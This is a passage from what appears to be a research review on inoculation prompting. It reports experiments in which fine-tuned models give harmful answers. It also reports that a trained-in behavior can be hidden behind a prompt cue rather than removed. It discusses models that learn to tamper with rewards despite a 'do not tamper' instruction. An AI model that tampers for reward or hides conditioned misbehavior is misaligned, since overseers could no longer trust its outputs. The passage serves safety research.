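The behavior also spread less widely when a model trained on its own answers, as it does in reinforcement learning. In one such experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions under an instruction that requested them, then asked it unrelated questions. With the original instruction in place, 11.6% of its answers were misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile to people, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers. Instructions similar or opposite to the original no longer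 produced any misaligned answers.

Africa and Holmes tried to remove the cue altogether. They inoculated models with an invented word that users cannot type, then deleted the word after training. When a model trained on reckless advice about extreme sports had been inoculated with an English instruction, typing that instruction made 32% of its answers misaligned, compared with only 0.1% when it had been inoculated with the invented word. However, the method failed for sycophancy and harassment, and they conclude that it hides the behavior rather than deleting it.

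These findings suggest that what a model learns may depend partly on the prompt. The override explanation leaves this possibility out because it assumes that learning is normal and the instruction only affects choice. The students who had obeyed Hayes and colleagues' alternating lights followed the schedule as soon as the lights went off, so what they had learned did not depend on the lights. By contrast, an inoculated model mostly stops showing the behavior when the prompt is removed, so part of what it learned does depend on the prompt. This difference may come more from the training than from the learner, since the students could see the same signals for each part of the schedule with or without the lights.

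Training can also change how a model interprets a prompt. In preliminary experiments, Wichers and colleagues found that inoculation may work less well when training lasts longer, and they suspect that training overrides the model's initial understanding of the instruction. Training could change a model's understanding of a prohibition in the same way. If a model is rewarded often enough for tampering when the prompt says "do not tamper," the instruction may stop discouraging tampering or even become a cue for it. Similarly, people in the two-key experiments learned to disobey instructions that were always wrong.

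Removing the prohibition at the end of training would help distinguish these outcomes. If the prompt had only kept the model from learning that tampering earns reward, the model should tamper little at first and then learn to tamper at the usual speed. If the prompt had become a cue for tampering, removing it should reduce tampering immediately. If the model had still occasionally tampered and earned reward for it, but the prompt had suppressed the habit, tampering should jump as soon as the prompt is removed, before any further training.
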